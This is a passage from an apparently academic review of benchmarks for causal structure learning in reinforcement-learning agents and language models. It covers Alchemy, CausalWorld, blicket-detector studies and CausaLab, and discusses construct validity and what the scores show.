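The models are unlikely to have run out of memory, though that would be the simplest explanation. Each description of the table takes about 60 words, so even 200 steps would add up to about 12,000 words, plus any reasoning in the record. All four models can take in much more than that at once.

A model might still use a long record badly. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, found some support for this in three search tasks. In one, a model has 48 guesses to find the highest point of a hidden curve. The small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 33 per cent of the maximum on average, but 66 per cent when the researchers split the guesses among four separate attempts and kept the best result. One long attempt could in principle do at least as well, so continuing from its own record seems to have made the model's search worse. But starting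 afresh also gives a model several chances at a lucky first guess, which may account for much of the gain.

The length of the record can't be the whole explanation in Alchemy. Without summaries, Claude 3.7 had to work from the full record, but it still did well when it had at least two of the three parts of the prior information. With less prior information, it probably lacked guidance on what to look for.

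The request for a summary may itself hint that potions keep their effects from one trial to the next. The main prompt, as Sawyer and colleagues print it, does not mention this, but asking a model to carry notes forward implies that old results still matter. Both printed summaries also have the same two headings, one for potion effects and one for the most valuable stone. Gemini may have copied these from its earlier notes, but if they came from the instructions, Gemini was told what was worth recording.

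*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a hint can matter and where it falls short. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash played sequences of ten short games that share a hidden rule. In one sequence, the model has to find a number between 1 and 1,000, and the answer is always one of the same three numbers. When the prompt did not mention a shared rule, all three models repeatedly went back to halving the range, although they could see the earlier answers.

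When given a vague hint that there might be a pattern, the models looked for one but often failed to use it. In a version with a range of about 10,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash noted that all nine earlier answers lay between 1461 and 2278, but then guessed 5365. A hint that the past matters is therefore not always enough, and a model may also have to put its conclusions in a form it can act on.

In another experiment by JafariRaviz and colleagues, periodic summaries raised Qwen2.5-7B's result on the hidden curve from 33 to as much as 62 per cent. The summaries still listed every point tried so far, so the gain did not come from discarding data. They also sorted the points, showed which parts of the curve the model had not explored and included a question about whether it was stuck, so they gave the model hints as well as organizing the evidence.

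A language model's summary is a rough version of the belief state that helped V-MPO, except that the model writes it itself. This seems the most plausible reason summaries help, but the published conditions cannot separate it from the effects of a shorter record and a hint.

Two further conditions would help to separate them. In one, the model would write summaries but keep the full record. In the other, it would get general advice of the same length instead of a summary. *Witness* (2026), a benchmark of puzzle games, includes a control of the second kind, comparing written rules with guidance of equal length that does not reveal the rules.

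Mittal and colleagues also had one agent play the first few games and a different agent take over with the record of those games. They used this method to compare two versions of the model Qwen3-8B, one trained on whole sequences of number-guessing games and one on single games. Using the sequence-trained version for the later games raised the reward in those games by 13 to 30 per cent, while using it for the earlier games instead raised the later reward by 1 to 17 per cent. The same swap in Alchemy could show whether ChatGPT-4o runs poor experiments or makes poor use of good ones.

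### When the rules change without notice

Sawyer and colleagues also ran episodes of 20 trials in which the chemistry changed without warning after the tenth, and they tracked the score in each trial. This test also included Gemini 1.5. If a model has learned the first chemistry, its score should drop at the change, because its knowledge is now wrong, and then recover as it learns the second. A steady score is not a sign that the model adapted, because the score also wouldn't drop if the model had never learned the first chemistry.

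Some models learned the new rules when they wrote summaries. A summary could preserve outdated rules, but the model can also delete them. The full record keeps ten trials of outdated evidence alongside the new results, so the model has to work out when the chemistry changed.

Alchemy's ideal observer would need a prior probability that the rules change before it could serve as a standard for this test. Its current model has one chemistry throughout, so soon after the switch no chemistry would fit all the evidence.

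### What a model may have read about Alchemy

The rules of Alchemy have been public since 2021, when Wang and colleagues released the game along with records of play and a paper that names the potion pairs. *Hypothesis Network Planned Exploration for Rapid Meta-Reinforcement Learning Adaptation* (2023), an earlier paper on HyPE, included a version of the game in natural language. All of this could be in a language model's training data.

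Sawyer and colleagues questioned the models to check whether they already knew the game. They found limited general knowledge of it, and no knowledge of the potion pairs or of the highest and lowest values. A model might use knowledge that it does not reveal when asked, but its play provides further evidence. ChatGPT-4o did much worse when the prompt left out the pairs, which would be odd if it already knew them. Gemini 2.5 hardly needed the prior information, so it may have either inferred the rules or remembered them. In the printed episode, though, it did not know at first that a stone could be worth 15, and it never recognized pink as the opposite of turquoise.

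Even a model that had memorized the paper would not know the current chemistry, because the game draws a new one for each episode. It would still have to run experiments, interpret them and plan. Reading the paper could, however, replace the outer loop of meta-RL. A high score from such a model would show that it can discover and use a particular chemistry within a known framework, but not that it found the framework.

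Researchers could test for remembered rules by changing the pairs, such as by making red the opposite of orange instead of green. A model that relied on the published pairs would make predictable mistakes. This test matters more for newer models, which may also have been trained on Sawyer and colleagues' prompts and sample games.

### No published scores for the models of 2026

The models in the study are now several generations old, and no published work seems to report how a language model released in 2026 plays Alchemy. Recent papers by Saha et al. and Elmoznino et al. use the game, but with small networks trained for the purpose.

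Results on other tasks suggest that newer models would do better on Alchemy. *CheeseBench* (2026) tests language models on learning tasks designed for laboratory rodents, on which rodents average 78.9 per cent. GPT-4.1, which is about as old as o4-mini, scored 55.6 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 86.7. Opus 4.7 also solved every trial of the radial arm maze, where an animal must remember which arms it has visited, while the best open-weight model solved only 10 per cent. The maze requires memory within a trial, but Alchemy also requires a model to carry rules from one trial to the next.

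Progress in exploration looks less even. On the hidden curve, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reached 72 per cent of the maximum with 48 guesses, while a program of a few lines reached 97 per cent.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Witness*, in which players have to discover the rules of unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 5 solved every level when the prompt stated the rules, so its main difficulty was discovering them. V-MPO also played Alchemy well when it was given the true chemistry. Alchemy may be easier for Opus 5 than the games in *Witness*, since all its chemistries follow the same few regularities and Gemini 2.5 already scored well. If newer models come close to the oracle's score, total scores will no longer distinguish them, and researchers will have to compare potion use and scores in the first few trials instead.

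## Environments that ask the agent for the causal answer

CausalWorld and Alchemy reward an agent for placing blocks or improving stones, so researchers have to infer what it has learned from its behavior. A more direct test is to let the agent experiment and then have it either answer a question that requires the right causal model or write the model down.

### A quiz about an intervention

Two years before Alchemy, some of the same researchers built a test of this kind, described in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019). Each episode uses a new random causal graph with five variables. Every pair of variables is either unconnected or joined by an edge with a weight of 1 or −1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible graphs. A variable's value is the weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent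 sees only four of the variables. The fifth has no causes but may influence several of the others, so it can be a confounder.

An episode lasts five steps. In the first four, the information phase, the agent picks a variable at each step and sees the values of all four visible variables. In the last step, the quiz, the environment sets one visible variable to −5 and tells the agent which one. The agent then picks a variable and earns its value as a reward. Picking at random earns −5/4 = −1.25 on average, and avoiding the variable at −5 earns 0. To earn more, the agent has to know which variables the intervention raises.

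An agent that has learned only correlations will sometimes get this wrong. Suppose H is the hidden variable, D is unconnected, and the other three follow these equations, each with its own noise:

A := H, B := −A, C := −A − B.

The quiz sets B to −5. The expected values of the other variables depend on whether the agent treats this as something it has observed or as an intervention:

| Variable | Expected value if B happens to be −5 | Expected value if B is set to −5 |
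|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 0 |
| C | 1.7 | 5 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

In ordinary data, a very low B usually goes with a high A, so the agent that relies on correlations picks A. But setting B from outside has no effect on A, so the agent earns about 0 instead of 5.

Dasgupta and colleagues trained agents under three conditions, each with a hand-written reference policy.

| Condition | What the agent sees when it picks a variable | Reference policy |
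|---|---|---|
| Observational | A sample in which the variable happens to be 5 | Knows all the correlations exactly, but treats the quiz as an observation |
| Interventional | A sample in which the environment has set the variable to 5 | Knows the true graph |
| Counterfactual | The same, but the quiz reuses the noise from the step before | Knows the true graph and works out the noise |

The agents were LSTMs that learned from reward alone. Dasgupta and colleagues tested them on 408 graphs that had not appeared in training under any labelling of the variables.

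In the observational condition, the agent earned significantly more than the reference policy, although it had seen only four samples. It beat that policy only when the variable in the quiz had a visible or hidden cause. If a variable has no causes, observing it and setting it have the same implications for the other variables, so correlations are enough to predict the effect of setting it. Agents that saw ordinary data and could not choose their samples did worse, though longer episodes helped them.

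An agent can learn the direction of causation here without intervening, because edges have fixed weights and the noise is the same size everywhere. If A has no causes and B is set to A plus noise, samples with A = 5 have an average B of 5, but samples with B = 5 have an average A of only 2.5. An agent trained on many graphs can learn to use this difference. The difference would not reveal the direction if weights and noise could take any size.

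Being able to intervene raised overall reward only marginally (p = 0.06). It made a clear difference when the hidden variable influenced both the variable in the quiz and another one, a case where the answer generally cannot be determined from observation alone.

In the counterfactual quiz, the agent must pick which variable would have been highest at the previous step if a given variable had been −5. It can work out the noise from the values it saw and reuse it. Agents earned more in this condition than in the interventional one, but only when several variables tied for the highest expected value. In all three conditions, agents that chose their own experiments did better than those whose experiments were random.

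An ordinary LSTM learned from reward alone to run useful experiments and act on the results, which V-MPO failed to do in Alchemy. The LSTM's task is much easier, with only four variables to try, no penalty for experiments, and a single decision after them. Each action number also refers to the same variable throughout, unlike the potion slots in Alchemy.

The quiz detects agents that rely on correlations, but it tests only one intervention per episode, so an agent can get a perfect score without knowing about edges that do not affect the answer.

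### Children and the blicket detector

Psychologists have long used a similar test with children. A blicket detector is a machine that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. A disjunctive machine needs only one blicket, while a conjunctive machine needs two at once. With two blickets, these rules match the last two wirings in the lamp room, where the lamp needs either switch or both.

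*Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) tested 85 children aged four and five on a virtual detector. Each child first watched demonstrations of two machines. Some children saw evidence that one machine was disjunctive and the other conjunctive, while the rest saw ambiguous evidence. The children then explored a third machine with three new objects for as long as they liked, and said which objects were blickets.

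Kosoy and colleagues use the term "causal overhypotheses" for beliefs about what kinds of rule are possible. Alchemy's five regularities play the same role, because they narrow down what a player has to test.

Kosoy and colleagues point out that rewarding an agent for lighting the machine would not encourage exploration, because the agent could put all the objects on the machine every time, like an agent that always raises both switches in the lamp room. Children lit the machine within 30 seconds on average, then continued for several minutes. Among those who had seen the informative demonstrations, 71 per cent gathered enough evidence to identify the blickets, compared with 32 per cent of the others. The children's answers were better than chance but far from perfect.

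Kosoy and colleagues count eleven possible structures, seven disjunctive and four conjunctive. If all are equally likely, the best policy identifies the right one in 3.55 tests on average, the minimum possible with yes-or-no tests. Children who had seen the informative demonstrations tried about 5.4 different combinations, but many still did not gather enough evidence.

However, about two thirds of the children checked whether the order of the objects mattered, and almost a fifth tried the machine with nothing on it. These tests are wasteful only for someone who already knows there are just eleven possibilities. An ideal observer is optimal only for the hypotheses its designers give it, so a player who does worse may be considering more possibilities rather than reasoning badly. This also applies to people or language models that play Alchemy without knowing its regularities.

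*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) gives learning agents a symbolic version of the detector. The agent experiments until it chooses to start a quiz, in which it labels each of the three objects as a blicket or not. It gains a point for each correct label and loses one for each mistake, so the maximum score is 3 and guessing earns 0 on average.

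RL agents with memory learned the task when their training covered all the rules, but did badly on rules they hadn't trained on. In one test, they trained on four rules and were tested on the other two. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the agents had mainly memorized patterns, but acknowledge that there may have been too few rules for them to learn a general method. A simple lookup table reached the maximum score after about 70 episodes, so success on familiar rules is weak evidence of causal learning.

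Other agents had too little evidence to learn from. A transformer trained to imitate random play scored 0.16, because random play starts the quiz with probability one half at every step, so it usually explores very little first. When the recorded play had to include 15 steps of exploration before the quiz, the score rose to 2.37.

The same study gave the language models GPT-3 and PaLM a full set of test results in words. Models that also received informative demonstrations usually chose the right kind of machine, but GPT-3 often wrongly listed objects as blickets. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes a 2025 experiment in which newer language-model agents reliably inferred disjunctive rules but failed on conjunctive ones. Adults show a similar bias, whereas young children explore more evenhandedly.

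The blicket quiz covers every object in the system, and agents can be compared with children, a comparison that CausalWorld and Alchemy lack. However, the system is small enough to memorize.

### Graphs that researchers can redraw

Larger graphs are harder to memorize, but it is also harder to check whether an agent has learned them. *Systematic Evaluation of Causal Discovery in Visual Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, Didolkar and colleagues, 2021) introduces two environments in which researchers control aspects of the causal structure. In the chemistry environment, which is unrelated to Alchemy, changing one block's colour can change the colours of other blocks, following any graph the researcher chooses. In the physics environment, heavier blocks push lighter ones. The intensity of a block's colour can indicate its weight, or the agent may have to discover the weight by pushing.

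Ke and colleagues score models indirectly rather than by counting correct edges, because most neural networks contain no explicit graph to compare with the true one, and different graphs can sometimes be equivalent. One set of measures tests how well a network predicts the results of random actions in familiar and changed environments. Another tests how often an agent that plans with the network can move the blocks into a target arrangement.

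Prediction scores did not consistently match success at the task. In the physics environment, most networks predicted fairly well, yet agents that planned with them did only slightly better than agents acting at random, especially with more blocks. Networks that represented each object separately generally did better on both measures, and their prediction scores were somewhat correlated with their task success, but the correlation did not hold across all networks and settings. Ke and colleagues conclude that researchers need to measure task success as well as prediction.

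How they measured prediction may explain part of the disagreement. Their ranking scores compare the predicted state with the true next state and many others, so a prediction can rank first without being exact, as long as it is closer to the true state than to the alternatives. The test actions are also random, whereas a planner looks for the action the network rates best. If the network overrates some actions, the planner is likely to choose them.

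These environments let researchers vary the difficulty of the graph while keeping the rest of the task similar. In the physics environment, the best networks scored over 90 on the ranking measures when predicting ten steps ahead with three blocks, but about 50 with five. In the chemistry environment, long chains of cause and effect were harder than graphs in which each block influenced at most one other. The ranking measures do not directly show which edges a network has learned.

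### CausaLab: writing down the graph

Language models can state the causal graph they infer, so the graph can be scored directly. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a language-model agent in a simulated laboratory with a new structural causal model for every episode. Each causal model has three to seven variables, such as a crystal's temperature, radiation and resonance frequency.

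The agent receives records of earlier measurements and can experiment on one crystal. In the standard setting, it gets two records and up to 4(k − 1) experiments for k variables, or 20 for six. It then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal, which follows the same equations but has different properties. At each step, it also writes its current hypothesis in a fixed format that lists the edges of the graph and gives an equation for the frequency, with coefficients.

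CausaLab's experiments differ slightly from Pearl's interventions. Suppose temperature := 10 + 2 × radiation, and radiation is 3. Under do(temperature = 50), the temperature would be 50 whatever the radiation. In CausaLab, the agent replaces only the base value of 10 with 50, so the temperature becomes 50 + 6 = 56 and still depends on radiation.

Yang and colleagues score the prediction and the hypothesis separately. The prediction must be exactly right. The score for the edges is F1, which combines the share of the agent's edges that are correct (precision, P) with the share of the true edges that it found (recall, R):

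F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If an agent lists six edges, four of them correct, and the true graph has eight, then precision is 4/6, recall is 4/8 and F1 is 0.57.

The two scores diverged most clearly with GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort on six-variable graphs. When the agent received only records, it predicted the frequency correctly in 92 per cent of episodes, but its F1 was 0.47. When it had both records and experiments, accuracy fell to 80 per cent and F1 rose to 0.80. With only experiments, it scored poorly on both measures.

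Part of this gap comes from how the question is designed. The agent can see all the second crystal's other properties, so it needs only the equation for the frequency. It can fit that equation to the records without knowing how the other properties affect one another, and the missing edges then lower its F1 but not its accuracy. Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz is stricter in this respect, because the environment sets a variable and the agent has to work out what happens to the rest. CausaLab has the advantage of a graph score, which shows when a correct prediction rests on an incomplete model.

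Further tests with the smaller GPT-5-mini on four-variable graphs changed one thing at a time:

| Condition | Correct predictions | Causal hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | Edge F1 of 0.79 |
| Hidden disturbances to variables other than the frequency | 40–54% | Edge F1 of 0.61 to 0.70 |
| Quadratic equations instead of linear ones | 24% | Much worse coefficients, but no loss of edge F1 |
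| Results of well-chosen experiments supplied | 90% | Lower edge F1 |

With quadratic equations, the agent could still find plausible causes but not the right formula, so a good graph did not lead to good predictions either. The last row is more surprising because the supplied experiments were chosen to be informative about the graph. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent used the results mainly to fit the frequency equation, and that it recovered the graph better when it chose its own experiments.

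Many runs failed because the agent stopped too early. Both successful and unsuccessful runs left about half the experiments unused, and the unsuccessful ones often ended with a hypothesis that contradicted the agent's own data. Asking the agent to check its hypothesis against the data before answering raised accuracy from 48 to 60 per cent. With one run on each of 50 graphs, the gain is only six episodes, so its size is uncertain.

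At every graph size, GPT-5.2 was the best of the four models tested, but even its accuracy fell to 64 per cent with seven variables. All the graphs are small and artificial. An agent may also understand a system better than its written hypothesis suggests, or write down edges that it does not use when predicting.

### Having the structure and using it

An agent that has the right graph still has to turn it into good actions. In *Outcome-Aware Agents*, Madapathi (2026) tested this step with a planner that simulates the results of each possible action and rejects those that look unsafe. In all five test systems with ten variables, the planner's learned model recovered the true graph exactly.

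Madapathi measured unsafe choices on a scale where 0 is the rate of a planner that knows the true equations and 1 is the rate of a planner that assumes nothing will change. The planner with the learned model scored 0.25. Giving it the true graph in advance only lowered the score to 0.24, so errors in the graph had little effect on its choices. The likely cause of its unsafe choices is inaccuracy in the equations it had learned for each variable.

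In an earlier version of the same work, Madapathi reported, without checking the learned graph, that the method made safety violations 36 times rarer than a transformer did. Madapathi later found that the model had learned an empty graph in every run, and withdrew the claim. The task had tested only whether a model could handle action values outside its training range.

Song and Cai (2027), in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents*, compared ways of giving causal information to language-model agents. One of their tests was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation. They report these success rates on 134 tasks:

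| Information or method | Success |
|---|---|
| Model that predicts from observed sequences | 37.31% |
| No world model | 41.79% |
| True causal structure | 42.54% |
| Task structure annotated by hand (better of two versions) | 45.52% |
| CausalCompose | 49.55% |

With only the true structure, the agent completed 57 of 134 tasks (42.54 per cent), one more than with no world model. CausalCompose, Song and Cai's method, infers causal links from records of actions and their results. While the agent works, it can also use those links to check whether a proposed action's prerequisites are met, predict the action's effects and compare them with what happens. Its graph cannot be more accurate than the true one, so its advantage over the true structure probably comes from how it uses causal information.

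The size of that advantage is uncertain. Seven percentage points is not much more than the standard error expected for a difference between two independent sets of 134 attempts. No whole number of successes out of 134 gives 49.55 per cent, so that figure may be an average over several runs. Song and Cai caution that results without confidence intervals are diagnostic comparisons rather than precise rankings.

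In another experiment, Song and Cai changed only how the agent uses the graph. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, agents with the true graph succeeded 45 per cent of the time, and 75 per cent when Song and Cai also highlighted the current goal. Agents with a graph inferred from data improved from 45 to 60 per cent. All these figures are multiples of 5, which is consistent with a test of only 20 tasks, but an increase of 30 points is large even for a small test.

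In Alchemy, by contrast, V-MPO played almost perfectly when it was given the true chemistry. It had the chemistry in its input throughout training, so it could learn from reward when each rule mattered. Song and Cai describe no comparable training for their language-model agents, which had to work out how to use the graph during the task.

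## What the scores are evidence of

A normalized score of 0.92 on Alchemy measures how well an agent did in one game. To conclude from it that the agent learned causal structure, or from a score of 0.07 that an agent can't learn it, we need a further assumption about what else could have produced the score.

### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem in tests of personality and intelligence. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, use "construct" for an attribute that a researcher assumes people have and expects to show up in their test results. Their examples include anxiety and the "ability to plan experiments". Nobody can observe such an attribute directly, so no single measurement is enough to show whether a test measures it. A test's construct validity is the degree to which its scores reflect the attribute they are said to measure.

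In one example, students' scores on a test correlate with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. If the test is used only to predict sweating, the correlation needs no interpretation. But a psychologist who concludes that the test measures anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. If it does, the results should differ when the threat is to students' money instead of their grades. Confidence in the anxiety explanation grows as its rivals fail such checks.

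Researchers also have to agree on what the attribute is. If one psychologist counts only physical attacks as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may convince the second that a test measures aggression and the first that it doesn't. "Causal structure learning" is ambiguous in the same way. Researchers who take it to mean robustness can reasonably say that CausalWorld's protocols test for it, though others may reasonably disagree if they take it to mean discovery.

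Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that a few influential benchmarks lack construct validity as measures of general progress in AI, although researchers commonly treat them as such measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, describes several more specific checks, including whether a test's tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and whether its scores correlate with those of tests for similar abilities and only with those. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the review found that more than half of the benchmarks it examined relied on a contested definition or none, and that slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence for their construct validity.

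Wang and colleagues did better than this with Alchemy, since most of their experiments tested rival explanations for a low score. But nobody seems to have checked whether methods that do well on Alchemy also do well on CausalWorld. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues for such comparisons using the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should agree to some degree if they all measure mathematical reasoning.

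### What an agent knows and what it does

A low score may also understate what an agent knows. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes this problem using the distinction from linguistics between competence and performance. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when prompted to use that knowledge.

Babies have poor motor control, so dropping a favourite toy doesn't show that they have no idea things fall. Psychologists instead showed them puppet shows in which some objects rested on a surface and others floated in mid-air. The babies stared longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expected them to fall.

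Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but not the grammar. Given this result, Firestone considers it safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

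The symbolic version of Alchemy resembles the sign-language experiment because it removes the need to see and move. V-MPO did no better in it than in the 3D version. But the symbolic version also added an obstacle, the numbered potions, so V-MPO's failure there is weaker evidence of missing competence than Nim's.

### Two inferences

The argument from a high score to an ability has two premises:

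1. The agent scored high.
2. An agent can score this high on this test only by discovering the hidden structure and using it.

It follows that the agent discovered the structure and used it. The argument from a low score runs the other way:

1. The agent scored low.
2. Nothing else stood in its way, so any agent with the ability would have scored high.

Therefore, the agent lacks the ability. Both arguments are logically valid, and both benchmarks usually establish the first premise by scoring agents automatically over hundreds of episodes, although the language models were scored on only ten episodes of Alchemy. The disagreements are about the second premise.

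| Benchmark | Does a high score require the structure? | Was the ability all that a low-scoring agent lacked? |
|---|---|---|
| CausalWorld | Not secured. An agent can become robust by practising in varied environments, without finding out anything about the current one. | Not secured. Poor motor control, too little training and a lack of memory can each lower the score. |
| Alchemy | Mostly secured for scores far above the random heuristic's, but not for skill at choosing experiments or for kinds of chemistry that were absent from training. | Partly secured. Wang and colleagues ruled out several other causes, but not the numbered potions. |

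A high score can also come from a flaw in the test. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) treats internal validity as a prerequisite for construct validity. A test has internal validity if its results come from the factor under study rather than from a confounder or a bias. The first dataset for *Do-JEPA* lacked internal validity because the sampling method revealed which blocks would respond.

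### A policy that copes with every mass and represents none

A CausalWorld policy could move a finger slowly behind the block until the block reaches the goal. The policy sends only target positions, and the robot's low-level controller supplies the force. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, keeping a 15-gram block sliding takes about 0.07 newtons, and keeping a 100-gram block sliding takes about 0.49. If the motors can supply both forces, each block stays against the finger and ends up in the same place.

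This policy would score the same on P1, which varies the mass within the training range, and P2, which varies it outside that range, even though it neither estimates the mass nor needs to. It relies on only one causal fact, that pushing a block moves it, which is true in every environment. Equal scores on the two protocols therefore show that a policy is robust to changes in mass, but not that it has learned what the mass is.

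CausalWorld allows a better test because a researcher can intervene in the middle of an episode. The agent would push a light block in one episode and a heavy block in another. In both episodes, the researcher would then return the block and the fingers to the same positions, at rest. The agent's current observations would be identical, so any systematic difference in its next push would come from its memory of the first push. The published baselines would fail this test because they have no memory.

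### An agent that knows the chemistry but cannot act on it

An agent that has worked out what every potion does but can't find the right slot, or keeps dropping the stone in the 3D game, would score close to the random heuristic. The argument from failure would then lead to the wrong conclusion.

Cronbach and Meehl recommend watching how people arrive at their answers. If students' errors on a mathematics test show that they often misread the questions, a low score doesn't imply they are bad at mathematics. Low scores in Alchemy may similarly reflect the numbering of the potions, since AlKhamissi and colleagues' small agent went from almost random play to a score of at least 0.71 once its actions named colours.

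Wang and colleagues conclude that V-MPO's poor performance was specifically tied to identifying the latent structure. Their evidence firmly supports only the narrower claim that V-MPO did not use the structure. Testing whether it had identified any of the structure would require a counterpart to the puppet show.

If an agent predicts what will happen next, a researcher could easily test what it knows about the potions by checking whether, after a green potion has changed a stone, the agent expects a red one to undo the change. If it does, the agent knows something about how the potions are paired, even if it plays badly.

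V-MPO doesn't predict the effects of potions, but researchers could train a small network to predict them from V-MPO's internal state. They would have to run the same test on an untrained copy of V-MPO, because Mikulik and colleagues found that even random networks can store enough of their history for this to work.

### An agent that recognizes old tasks

An agent might also score well by recalling familiar tasks. Wang and colleagues trained agents for so long that even the rarest chemistries came up about 15 times each on average in the 3D version, and far more often in the symbolic version.

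With that much repetition, a large network could in principle store a plan for every chemistry. It would still have to run experiments to recognize which one applied, so its score would reflect some discovery. The ideal observer also works from a fixed list of chemistries. Only a test on chemistries the network had not stored would distinguish it from an agent that had learned Alchemy's general regularities, because only the latter could still work out what the potions did.

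Wang and colleagues don't mention keeping any chemistries out of training, so the agents that succeeded, such as V-MPO with the counting task, may have done so partly by recalling chemistries they had already seen. This hardly matters for V-MPO's low score without that task, since the agent failed despite any help from recall.

Holding back a random tenth of the chemistries would be a fairly weak test, because the agent would have seen all their parts in other combinations. A stricter test would remove a whole type of effect from training. For example, green potions might never change a stone's size during training but do so in every test episode. An agent that draws conclusions from its experiments should handle this change.

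### Whether Alchemy tests causal learning at all

An agent could earn a perfect score in Alchemy without being able to tell whether something causes an effect or is only correlated with it. The agent chooses every potion itself, so no hidden common cause can mislead it about what a potion does, and it need only predict the results of its own actions. Dasgupta and colleagues' quiz, by contrast, detects agents that rely on correlations.

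The usual reply is that acting is intervening, so predicting the effect of one's own action is already causal prediction. Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels: which things occur together, what would happen if someone did something, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. A player who asks what the green potion will do to a stone is asking a second-level question.

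Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, states the reply as an assumption that choosing action a has approximately the same effect as do(a). Nayebi then proves that if an agent does well on a certain set of bets about the results of its actions, it must know roughly what those actions do. Suppose the right bet wins with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2. An agent that bets wrongly 10 per cent of the time wins with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, 7.5 per cent below the maximum of 0.8. An agent with a small average shortfall can't be choosing wrongly very often, unless many of the bets are close calls.

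Nayebi's assumption holds exactly in Alchemy, because the program applies a potion's effect regardless of why the agent chose it. The reply therefore succeeds. Alchemy tests whether agents learn the effects of interventions, but not whether they can separate those effects from misleading correlations, because the environment is designed so that they don't have to.

Knowing what every action does is not always enough for the third level. Suppose each stone could be used only once, and the green and red potions each improved half of all stones. In one version of the game, the same stones respond to both potions, while in another, every stone responds to exactly one. Experiments would give the same success rates in both versions. But if green failed on a stone, red would also have failed in the first version and would have worked in the second. Nayebi shows that this problem is general, except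 in environments without randomness. Alchemy's potions always have the same effect under a given chemistry, so a player who knows the chemistry can also say what another potion would have done.

### What passive learners can do

Some researchers have argued that a system trained only on recorded data can't get beyond the first level. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, by Lampinen and colleagues, tests this claim, and its design also helps answer the objection to Alchemy.

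In the simplest experiment, every episode had a new causal graph with five variables, A to E. The agent had five steps to explore and was then told which variable to maximize. It trained by copying an expert that intervened on each variable in turn and then took the best action. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to change to raise E. The agent found the new link by experimenting and earned close to the maximum reward.

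Lampinen and colleagues also compared the agent's choices with four simpler strategies. One repeats whichever intervention produced the highest value of the target variable, and another repeats the intervention that changed the target most, reversing it if necessary. The other two rely on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's significantly better than any of these strategies did. In a follow-up test, agents that could watch the variables but not intervene failed.

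Here too, nothing confounded the agent's own experiments. But memorized effects would not have covered a link that was absent from training, and the comparison makes several shortcuts unlikely. This suggests that learning the effects of one's own actions can be a real causal skill if it extends to unfamiliar links. The Alchemy scores do not yet establish this, because the tests on the full game included no effects that were absent from training.

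The recorded data contained the expert's interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that an experiment is still an experiment when someone reads about it instead of running it. The text used to train language models describes many experiments. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, received four worked examples of a game in which either colour, shape or texture determines the reward. The examples covered only two of these properties, but Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the third one mattered, though only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

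Lampinen and colleagues don't conclude that passive learning is as good as active learning or that confounding is harmless. Their graphs were also small and contained no loops.

### A theorem about robust agents

The reply that acting is intervening gives little reason to treat CausalWorld scores as evidence of causal knowledge, because the benchmark's protocols mainly measure robustness. Richens and Everitt (2024) provide the best support for treating robustness as causal knowledge in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They prove that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes. The agent's regret is the difference between its expected reward and that of the best possible policy after each change. The causal model becomes exact as the regret falls to zero.

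The proof shows how to reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) gives an example with two unnamed variables, which could be a switch and an unreliable lamp. The agent earns a point for correctly guessing whether the lamp is on, without seeing it. The lamp is off with probability 0.7 if the switch is down and 0.1 if it is up.

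A researcher can work out these numbers from the agent's guesses. The researcher tells the agent that someone will put the switch down with probability q, and will otherwise turn on the lamp directly. Guessing "off" is right with probability 0.7q, and guessing "on" with probability 1 − 0.7q, so a perfect agent changes its guess when q reaches 5/7. If p is the unknown probability that the lamp is off when the switch is down, the two guesses are equally good when pq = 1 − pq, so p = 1/(2q) = 0.7. A similar test gives a probability of 0.1 that the lamp is off when the switch is up. The two probabilities differ, so the switch affects the lamp. In larger systems, the researcher works backwards from the reward in the same way, one variable at a time.

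The theorem covers all changes to a variable that depend only on its own value, such as fixing it or adding a constant, and random mixtures of such changes. CausalWorld's protocols fail to meet the theorem's conditions in several ways.

| Condition | CausalWorld |
|---|---|
| The agent's decision does not alter the things that its reward depends on. | The robot's task is to move the blocks that determine its score. |
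| No single policy is best in every environment. | Unknown. For block mass, one way of pushing may always work. |
| Regret is low after every change of the permitted kind, to any variable, and after every mixture. | Twelve protocols cover a small selection of changes, and each reports an average. |
| Someone can compare the agent with the best possible policy. | The score is the filled fraction of the goal, with no ideal observer for comparison. |

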